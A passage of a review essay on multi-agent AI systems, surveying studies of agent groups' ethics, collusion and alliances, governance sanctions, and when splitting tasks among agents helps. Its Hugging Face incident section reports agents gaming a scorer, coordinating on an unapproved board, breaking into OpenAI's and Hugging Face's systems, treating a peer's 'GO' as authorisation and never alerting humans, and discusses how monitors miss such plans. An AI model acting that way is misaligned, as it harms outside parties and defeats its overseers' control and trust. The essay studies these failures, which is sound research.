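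A grading model scored each proposal as a business plan and for ethics, based on how well it agreed with principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The other two jobs were software projects, which the researchers scored by running the finished code. One project was a news recommender for a site where false stories attracted more views. The other was a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

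With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In the consulting jobs, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but without refusals it was still 2.27. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also preferred the single agent's ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

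The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, gave little thought to ethics because nobody had made it part of their job. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the messages and then stopped writing to those agents. Review didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news project, an agent that had written a balanced ranking algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out the contradiction.

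The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the groups' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis project, on a scale from 0 to 1. It stayed at 0.14 in the news project, although both the group and the single agent behaved better than before. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both in groups and alone, and GPT-5-mini's groups were less effective than its single agents because they often failed at basic tasks such as formatting an email.

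Simulations like these may exaggerate the danger, since the researchers chose jobs in which profit and ethics conflict. Most office work offers less temptation, and real projects involve many more documents and people. Shen and colleagues reply that they claim only that good behaviour by a single agent sometimes disappears in a group, which is reason enough to test groups separately. Their results support that claim but not a general rule that groups behave worse, especially since better training nearly removed the gap in two of the three kinds of job.

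Huang and colleagues studied a wider range of failures, 15 in all, in small simulated markets, teams and committees. In one simulation, agents had to divide up required tasks, some less rewarding than others. In 9 of 18 runs, they did not cover all the tasks within five rounds. Huang and colleagues also found that telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion often had little effect when the rules still rewarded the opposite.

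In another simulation, agents A, B and C each needed 10 hours on a shared processor, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that had finished the first half of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. A did this for C in four of six runs and never for B. In some of these runs, A wrote that it was creating an ally. When the favour was free, A and C tended to take turns and finish their jobs while B was left out. An $80 fee weakened such alliances.

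The alliance harmed B, but it let two agents finish, whereas none would have finished if all three had taken turns. Their first stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours, no second stage would have fitted into the remaining two, and no agent could have afforded one at the higher price. The rates show that this behaviour occurs, but with so few runs and such artificial rules, they are weak estimates of how often it would occur in real systems.

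### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some began communicating through a message board that no human had approved. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The incident began with tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models had previously solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Most had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. It didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores.

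OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the rest. The researchers think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

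Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. When a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

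Peer influence also sometimes restrained agents. One agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, and obeyed when another vetoed the idea as social engineering. OpenAI also found that some agents refused to take part and others acted to stop a transfer of private data. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

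OpenAI could redact the outside report, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. There was so much text that they had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read much of it. They worry that these agents may have described the attackers too charitably or exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) therefore treats the record as partial evidence, biased in an unknown direction.

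### How much the group contributed

OpenAI hadn't applied its usual safeguards to this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In a later test, the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents with normal safeguards would do the same.

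The lack of monitors explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why the agents joined in. Anderson adds that monitors usually follow one agent at a time, so they can miss a harmful plan whose separate parts look innocent. That is a serious problem in cases like the spying campaign, but it matters less here because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Monitoring also requires people to act on what they see. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was.

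A more damaging objection to the bold claim is that these agents weren't safe to begin with. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded these attempts. Anderson concedes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, so their peers may only have given them an excuse. The same selection affects the outside report's finding that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack took part in the attack. That figure is weak evidence about agents that weren't looking for a way to cheat. To isolate the effect of the group, researchers would have to give agents the same impossible tasks with and without access to one another.

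Anderson replies that a group can make existing misbehaviour much more dangerous. Agents used methods that others had discovered, and an agent with doubts could find hundreds of others carrying on. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together on approved tasks. If so, training that makes agents better at working together can also make them too willing to follow each other's instructions. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

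Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit help. The incident only partly supports this prediction. Agents did seek help when stuck, but the group kept trying to pass its test even with hundreds of members and access to another company's servers.

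## The case that organisation decides how a group behaves

If well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group, the cause may lie in how the group is organised. On this view, most group failures come from missing rules, roles and incentives, and developers can repair them much as people repair their own institutions. A budget or a court can change how people act by changing their incentives, without changing their character. *Institutional AI* (2026) takes this view furthest. It seeks to guarantee safety through monitoring, rewards and sanctions that apply while the agents run, rather than through what a model learns in training. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue more modestly that safety will also depend on the world the agents share.

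*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The population settled on a shared name and could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference individually.

### Five failures that human groups share

Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) starts from the idea that sensible choices by individuals can add up to a poor outcome for their group, even if they all want the same thing. This idea is basic to political economy, the study of how societies make collective decisions. The paper examines five classic failures of this kind, four of which Anthropic had seen in its internal groups of a few to thousands of agents. It uses controlled reproductions to test whether rules, processes and incentives from research on human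 groups can help.

The five failures have different causes and call for different remedies, as some invented cases show:

- *Overuse of a common resource*, or the tragedy of the commons. Ten agents share a test server. An extra test saves an agent three minutes but delays all ten, itself included, by one minute. Each agent gains two minutes by running the test, but if all ten do so, each loses seven. A quota or a fee can prevent this.
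- *Rule proliferation.* Each new rule may be reasonable, but every agent has to read all of them. If 50 agents each add a 100-token rule to a shared file, each agent then has 5,000 tokens of rules in its context. Expiry dates would keep the file short.
- *Coordination failure.* Two agents that each pick one of two tasks at random will pick the same one half of the time. They need only a list on which an agent can claim a task.
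- *Information cascades.* Agents that decide in turn may see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If each agent's own clue is right 70% of the time and the first two choose the same option, the third should copy them even against its own clue, and so should everyone after it. Agents can avoid this by recording their own judgement before they see anyone else's.
- *Free riding.* An unnoticed error costs every agent 2, and checking for it costs the checker 1. One check protects everyone, so each agent would rather leave it to another. In the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, nobody checks 25% of the time in a group of two and 42% of the time in a group of five. Naming one reviewer solves the problem, and the reviewer has a reason to comply if nobody else will check.

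Partial observation makes some of these failures more likely. An agent that sees only its own test results may not know that it is delaying nine others. Sanctions don't fix every failure. The two agents that picked the same task had no conflict of interest, and a fine would not have given them the information they lacked.

Anthropic's observations are worth taking seriously because the failures arose in systems it was using, rather than only in scenarios designed to provoke them. It expects institutional fixes to help with some of the problems, at least in the short run, but describes its experiments as an early hint of which tools carry over to agents. A remedy that works in a controlled reproduction may still fail in the original system, where agents have other tasks and more ways around a rule.

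### A market with public rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions directly in a companion experiment, also titled *Institutional AI*. Two agents each run a firm and decide each round how much of two goods to produce. The more the firms make of a good, the lower its price. The agents can't send each other messages, but they see recent outputs, prices and profits, and they keep notes between rounds. The market comes from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which agents divided the market by each concentrating on one good, without being told to.

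The two firms in that earlier market would each earn more by dividing it than by competing. If they make Q units of a good in total, its price is 100 − Q/2. Firm 1 can make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, customers pay 70 a unit and each firm earns 1,800 a round, about 356 more.

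To deter this, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain:

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. If p is one half, S has to be at least 711 in this example. The condition doesn't require agents to value honest competition, only to care about profit and respond to penalties.

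Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues turn this idea into a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the possible states of a firm and the permitted moves between them. A firm can go from active to warned, then to fined, then to suspended, and it can also move back. One program checks for suspicious patterns, such as a firm specialising heavily in one good. Another applies the penalties, but it can make only the moves listed in the graph, and it records each one in a permanent log. The fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Suspension stops a firm's production for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earn a credit that can reduce a fine.

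Each rule states who it applies to, what they must do, when it applies and what happens if they break it. In a second condition, the agents had only a written ban on collusion and market division, with no penalty. In a third, they had no rules. The researchers ran each condition 90 times and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good.

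| Outcome | No rules | Written ban only | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six model pairings, three with copies of the same model and three with different models. The written ban had no consistent effect. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban.

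The threat of punishment alone was rarely enough. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Every round, the firms also received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover, which the written ban didn't provide. Some of the improvement may therefore come from frequent, specific feedback. A condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

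Another difficulty is that the program that punishes firms monitors much the same measures the researchers use to score collusion. Suppose each firm in the example made 30 units of each good. The price would again be 70, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition, yet the collusion score would be 0. The monitoring program might detect this because it also checks for outputs that stay too similar. Profits were 16% lower with sanctions than with no rules, which may reflect stronger competition, but the fines also reduce profits. The experiment is good evidence that sanctions can break up this form of market division, but weaker evidence that customers paid competitive prices.

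### One owner, several owners or none

The governance graph worked in a market where one authority could see every firm's output, take its profits and remove it. Whether anyone has such power outside a simulation depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that all the agents are sure to share:

| Tier | Who can set rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
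| Singular | One organisation, for every agent | A company's own claims-processing system |
| Federated | Several organisations, under rules they have agreed | A marketplace where each firm deploys its own agent |
| Open | No central authority | Agents that meet on the open internet |

Under singular governance, the owner can change any agent's instructions, tools or permissions, and can remove a conflict of interest by scoring agents on the group's result. In a federated system, each organisation controls only its own agents, and a rule that helps the group may cost one member money. Members have to agree on who monitors, who pays and who settles disputes. In an open environment, an organisation may not know whose agent it is dealing with, and failures can spread across a population of agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that, from the first setting to the last, controls depend less on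 the deploying organisation and more on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

Evidence is also harder to gather across organisations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that separate organisations may lack an authority they all trust to vouch for agents and records, and that privacy law can stop them from pooling their logs. A marketplace could still run something like the governance graph if members accepted its fines as a condition of entry. On the open internet, someone would first have to build a way to identify and penalise agents.

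Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as in existing markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a vast economy of agents is likely to emerge without a plan and with few barriers to the human economy, so failures could spread from one to the other. They suggest designing parts of the agent economy in advance, for example by using auctions to allocate scarce resources. An auction could discourage overuse of a shared server by charging agents to use it, but the result would be fair only if the agents started with fair budgets.

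### Where agents differ from people

Human institutions depend heavily on lasting identities. A trader who cheats may lose customers for years, while an agent's owner can delete it and start a copy under another name. If a new identity costs c, the owner never needs to lose more than c to escape a sanction, so the condition for deterrence becomes

p × min(S, c) ≥ Δπ.

In the market example, with p at one half, even a very large fine would not deter an agent that could get a new identity for less than 711. A fresh copy also has no information about earlier punishments unless someone puts it in the copy's context.

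One answer is to attach the penalty to the person or company behind the agent. Baronchelli draws on Thomas Hobbes, who held that people are bound by the agreements their authorised representatives make. Another answer is to require an identity that an agent can't forge or easily replace. Both work better within a marketplace that checks its members than on the open internet. Neither settles who is responsible for a price or convention that thousands of agents produce together and no owner authorised. Because agents can be copied, an organisation can also run the same agents under several sets of rules before it chooses one, an advantage that human institutions lack.

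The people or programs enforcing the rules may also see no more than the agents do. In the simulated market, the monitoring program knew every firm's output exactly. A team lead that receives only summaries would find collusion much harder to detect, and agents may hide their coordination in messages that look harmless. If the probability of detection in the example fell to 10%, the penalty would have to rise to about 3,556, roughly two rounds' profit from collusion. Higher penalties also make false accusations more harmful, and these are a risk because some specialisation is normal even in a competitive market. Speed adds to the problem, and Anthropic warns in its August study that present institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough.

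Even with good information, a rule that works in one setting may be useless in another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, while a rule that agents read their messages before ordering helped with group food orders. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect their ladder of warnings and penalties to transfer to auctions, online forums and shared resources if designers replace the detectors. However, building detectors is a large part of the work, and the experiment covers only one kind of market with two firms. The researchers also warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

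### Whether better models would make institutions unnecessary

A rival view holds that agents will learn to coordinate as models improve, and some evidence supports it. Shen and colleagues varied the size of their simulated organisations, the share of specialists and the layout (flat, hierarchical, centred on a hub or random). These changes made little difference to the ethics gap between groups and single agents. Within the organisation, the proportion of agents with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour did matter, but switching from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 had a much larger effect. Jwalapuram and colleagues had also found that specialist role prompts added little.

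These results count against the idea that any sensible organisation chart will make agents behave well. They are weaker evidence against sanctions and incentives, because Shen and colleagues varied who worked with whom but not the consequences for an agent that ignored a colleague's ethical concerns. Opus 4.5 had undergone specific testing for safety as an agent, so its better behaviour may not result from greater ability.

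Recent models can also end some conflicts themselves. According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's August experiments, Claude Mythos 5 agents with incompatible tasks reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. But they did so after sabotaging one another, and they then asked a human to step in, so they still needed an authority to decide whose task should prevail. The report concludes that making models smarter doesn't by itself produce coordination.

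*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* notes that most earlier work imposed fixed roles, workflows or rules for combining answers, which left open how well agents organise themselves.

Greater ability should help most where agents misunderstand each other or overlook a plan that would suit them all, but it doesn't remove a bad incentive. In the server example, a perfectly rational agent that cares only about its own task still runs the extra test. More capable agents might agree on a quota and find a way to enforce it, but they would then be creating their own institution, which might serve them at the expense of outsiders. The firms in the market experiment ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results don't show whether stronger models would need fewer fines or find better ways to avoid them.

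## When dividing a task among agents pays

A fresh agent avoids the mistakes that come with a long context, but each handoff can lose information. Anchan and Sen turn this trade-off into formulas for when to divide a task and how many steps to give each agent.

### A model of long contexts and handoffs

In their model, a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is g = −ln(1 − ε), so it succeeds with probability e⁻ᵍ. Losses add up, so the whole task succeeds with probability e⁻ᴳ, where G is the total loss from all steps and handoffs.

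Their running example is a ledger that an agent reconciles one transaction at a time. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a step with c tokens in context has a loss of

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c.

A single agent has 1,400 tokens in context at the first step and 9,000 at the twentieth, so its chance of failing a step rises from 0.9% to 4.6%. Over 20 steps its total loss is

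G = 20 × 0.002 + 0.000005 × (20 × 1,000 + 400 × 210) = 0.56,

where 210 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20. It therefore succeeds with probability e⁻⁰·⁵⁶, or 57%.

Now let four agents take five transactions each. The first has a loss of 0.065. Each later agent also reads a 300-token summary, which raises its loss to 0.0725, and each handoff adds 0.02. The total is

G = 0.065 + 3 × (0.0725 + 0.02) = 0.3425,

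which gives a 71% chance of success. The same formulas give these results for other ways of dividing the 20 steps:

| Agents | Steps each | Total loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.560 | 57% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.395 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.343 | 71% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.407 | 67% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.589 | 56% |

Twenty agents do slightly worse than one because they need 19 handoffs. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/a), where h is the loss per handoff and a is the extra loss from carrying one more step's text. Here h is 0.02 and a is 400 × 0.000005 = 0.002, so the best number is about 4.5. Dividing the task among four agents would still be better than using one as long as the loss per handoff stayed below 0.0925.

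If a longer context did not reduce accuracy, every handoff between agents would have drawbacks but no benefit, and one agent would always do at least as well as several. The data processing argument for a single agent has the same assumption and conclusion.

These formulas also apply to a single agent that writes itself a summary and clears its context, since it has the same handoff loss and gets the same benefit. Separate agents do better only if they have some other advantage, such as working at the same time, which they can't do on a ledger where each balance depends on the one before.

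### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration. They then had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, keep the running balance of generated ledgers. Some transactions reversed or released one from three to twelve steps earlier and gave only its ID, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

The single agent's failure rate rose from 2.7% per step with under 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with over 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, the researchers ran the same five transactions twice, once in the original conversation and once from a note. After correcting for the shorter context, they estimated a loss of 0.036 per handoff. From these measurements, they predicted that agents with five transactions each would overtake a single agent at about 10 transactions. They tested longer ledgers, with 100 at each length:

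| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These rates exclude percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the balance is already wrong. The five-step agents also reached the correct final balance more often. On the shortest ledgers, they did so 64% of the time, compared with 49%.

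The predictions are good, given that they used no results from the divided runs. But the test covers one model and one task, and no ledger was short enough for a single agent to outperform a group. The estimate of the handoff loss is also very uncertain (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18). The researchers settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs were complete.

The task also suits handoffs unusually well. Each note listed the open holds and the last twelve transactions, which is as far back as any later transaction could refer. Both systems had the same token limit per step, but the notes didn't count toward it. On the shortest ledgers, the five-step agents generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 transactions, they generated about the same number, but the single agent read ten times as much text.

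A pilot with the same model suggests that the content of a long context matters as well as its length. When Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems, the share of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5%. Most of those replies still contained the right number. Repeating the format instruction next to the question might fix the missing answer lines with less computation than adding an agent.

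### What the message has to carry

The ledger notes could be short because later agents needed only a few facts. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared tasks that differ in how much information later agents need. In one condition, a single agent worked through a fixed list of subtasks with all its earlier work in context. In the other, separate agents split the same subtasks, and each received only a short message from the agent before it. Both conditions had the same limit on total steps.

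The researchers describe the gain from a handoff as

H(M | m) − βΔ,

where M is the earlier agent's context and m is the message. H(M | m) is the amount of information that the message leaves out, and Δ is the part of it that the next agent needed. The weight β is larger for stronger models, which are less distracted by irrelevant text and so have more to lose from a summary. Yu and colleagues didn't measure β or either amount of information directly, so the formula explains the direction of their results but can't predict their size.

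The table shows how many percentage points the separate agents gained, with the weakest model on the left and the strongest on the right.

| Task | What the message must carry | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | The object's location | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Broad web searches | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | Little, as most checks are local | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
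| Online shopping | Product details and search history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office tasks | Exact identifiers, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans, strict constraints | Details of the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

With the strongest model, separate agents did slightly better than a single agent on tasks where a short message was enough, and worse on the others. Even the small gains depend on which single agent is used for comparison, because following the fixed list of subtasks can lower a single agent's score. On the household tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.3% as an ordinary single agent without the list and 89.5% as separate agents. The weakest model still did better as separate agents, scoring 54.5% compared with 36.6% as an ordinary single agent.

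### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues made a much broader comparison, running nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks as single agents and in independent, centralised, peer-to-peer and hybrid groups. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Most groups had three working agents.

The changes below are relative to the single agent's average score. On financial analysis, for example, the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks, an increase of 80.8%.

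| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Change with a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% (independent) to +80.8% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Questions with scattered evidence | 31.8% | −35% (independent) to +9.2% (peer-to-peer) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% (independent) to +5.6% (peer-to-peer) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralised), +1.7% (independent) |
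| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) to −2.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) to −39.1% (hybrid) |

The tasks at the two extremes have very different structures. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

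Independent groups did worst on five of the six benchmarks. Their collector took no vote, so these results don't count against self-consistency.

Compute was less evenly matched than Kim and colleagues' description of the design suggests. They describe total iterations and reasoning tokens as equal, but their listed settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the three workers in a centralised group up to 45 in total. On average, single agents took 7.2 turns and centralised groups took 27.7. Centralised groups had almost the same overall success rate as single agents, but about a third as many successes per token. Some of their gain on financial analysis may therefore come from doing more research. The groups' losses on PlanCraft are more striking because they had extra turns.

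### The 45% threshold and the R-squared

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 260 configurations. It predicts that adding agents lowers the score when a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236z, where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

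The exact threshold is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The evidence for the downward slope also weakens when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark, with the p-value rising from 0.004 to 0.105. The threshold matched 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in programming and command-line work, but each configuration had only 20 tasks. WorkBench is an exception, since peer-to-peer groups outperformed a single agent that already scored 62.9%. A strong single agent plausibly leaves less room for improvement, but the 45% threshold is only a rule of thumb.

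The regression explains about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out when it was fitted (cross-validated R² = 0.373). Its typical error is still about 79% as large as the error from always guessing the average. A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so measures of coordination such as message density and overhead add very little to the predictions.

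This R² shows that the regression captures some broad tendencies on these six benchmarks. We can't use the regression to forecast how well a particular system will do or to show that coordination overhead caused a failure. The R² is also weak evidence of how well the regression would predict results on new kinds of task, because the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest.

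Choosing a structure may be easier than predicting a score. The regression correctly identified the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it ranked the hybrid structure first for all three, and a centralised or peer-to-peer group did better each time.

### Coordination, extra samples and extra thinking

A group can also outperform a single agent just by making more attempts. *PACE* separates three ways to use extra computation: more samples (independent attempts followed by a vote), more thinking (one longer line of reasoning) and more agents (attempts that can draw on one another). It attributes a gain to communication only if the group beats a non-communicating baseline that uses at least as many resources.

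In the audited study where groups beat a single run but lost to a majority vote, the extra samples alone added about 7.6 percentage points, which is more than the groups' apparent gain over a single run. Five audited studies compare groups with both a single run and repeated sampling. Across these studies, groups beat a single run in 123 comparisons but failed to beat repeated sampling in 53 of them.

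An equal number of answers isn't a fair match for a debate, because debaters also read one another's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the latest answers, the debate costs as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, that is 23 answers.

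In a controlled test on 250 exam questions, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%. Repeated sampling with a vote scored 58.1% without using more tokens. The estimated gap of 1.5 points could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from debate being 6.5 points behind to 3.5 points ahead. Another system, in which a model combined other models' answers, scored 7.2 points below voting, a clear difference.

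The test couldn't isolate the effect of extra thinking, because the model has no thinking mode and used slightly fewer tokens when asked to think more. Tran and Kiela's comparison, where a single agent did best at a moderate thinking budget, is better evidence about that effect.

*PACE* also tested a task in which each agent held only part of the evidence, so communication could add information. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 separate answers using about the same compute. But random guessing among the four options would score 25%, and agents that received messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8%. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. Exchanging messages disrupted the agents' shared wrong answer, but the content of the messages doesn't seem to have helped.

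### How many agents

Even when a few agents do better than one, adding more may reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of one to eight copies of the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the answer. With the larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, accuracy often rose and then fell as the group grew (an *inverted U*), while with the small versions it only fell.

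A larger group also produces a longer conversation, so Li and colleagues padded the context to a fixed length with neutral text. Qwen2.5-72B's score on abstract algebra rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, but still fell to 64.7% with eight. They conclude that the decline comes from coordination rather than context length. The padding is an imperfect control because neutral text may do less harm than a long, relevant discussion, as the contrast between Anchan and Sen's two experiments suggests.

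The curve is also uncertain because each subject had only 17 questions. Every group answered them three times, so those percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which did worse on philosophy with a few agents and partly recovered with eight.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the gains of centralised groups built on Gemini 2.5 Pro diminished beyond five. These numbers depend on how the agents communicate. ScaleMAS, which uses a searchable store, kept improving with far larger groups in some tests. The inverted U is therefore stronger evidence against putting all the agents in one conversation than for a universal best group size.

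### Whether better models need less help

On a fixed task, the benefit of dividing the work usually shrinks once a single agent does it well. Yu and colleagues' results show this most directly, and the 45% threshold also supports it. But a model also has to be good enough to use the help, so the benefit doesn't fall steadily as models improve. A model that already fails with a short context, for example, gains little from a fresh one. Li and colleagues' small models gained nothing from working in a group, and the hand-designed group for share-price questions helped GPT-5 far more than GPT-4o.

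Newer models can still do better in groups. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 36% with a single agent to 50% with the best group, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2's rose only from 45% to 48%, a difference that could be chance on 100 tasks. Kim and colleagues give all three models the same score for general ability, so a single agent's success rate on the task may better predict how much a group will help.

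Models that handle long contexts better can do more of a task before a handoff helps, but their users may also give them longer tasks. None of these experiments includes a model newer than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3, so they don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 gain from dividing the same tasks.

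## How agents with a shared goal fail to coordinate

Unlike agents that work in sequence, agents that work at the same time on connected parts can't read each other's finished work before starting their own. For example, two programmers can each write a change that works alone, but the program may break when they combine the changes. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in coding, where tests show whether the combined work runs.

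### Two agents, two features

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, built 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task gives two agents separate copies of the same code and a different feature to add, and each agent sees only its own feature's description. The researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so the two features are compatible. But in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' solutions to the separate features conflict. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

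The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files. When both finish, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, one agent adds both features alone.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
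| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

When working in pairs, the two strongest models succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half their solo rate. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, so coding difficulty doesn't explain the whole loss. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten.

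On 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that must pass, some decline is inevitable, but this decline is steeper than independent failures would produce. If each feature passed independently 83% of the time, success would be 69% with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four.

### Why messages did not help

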